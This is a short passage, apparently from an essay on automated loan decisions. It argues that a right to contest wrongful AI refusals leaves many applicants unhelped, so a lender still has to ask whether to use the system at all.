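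Applicants could improve on this by giving her information that the AI didn't have. But 20 of the wrongly refused applicants never complain, perhaps because they don't know they can, and she rejects the complaints of another 12. A right to contest decisions therefore doesn't remove the need for Green's first step, which is to ask whether the lender should use the system at all.
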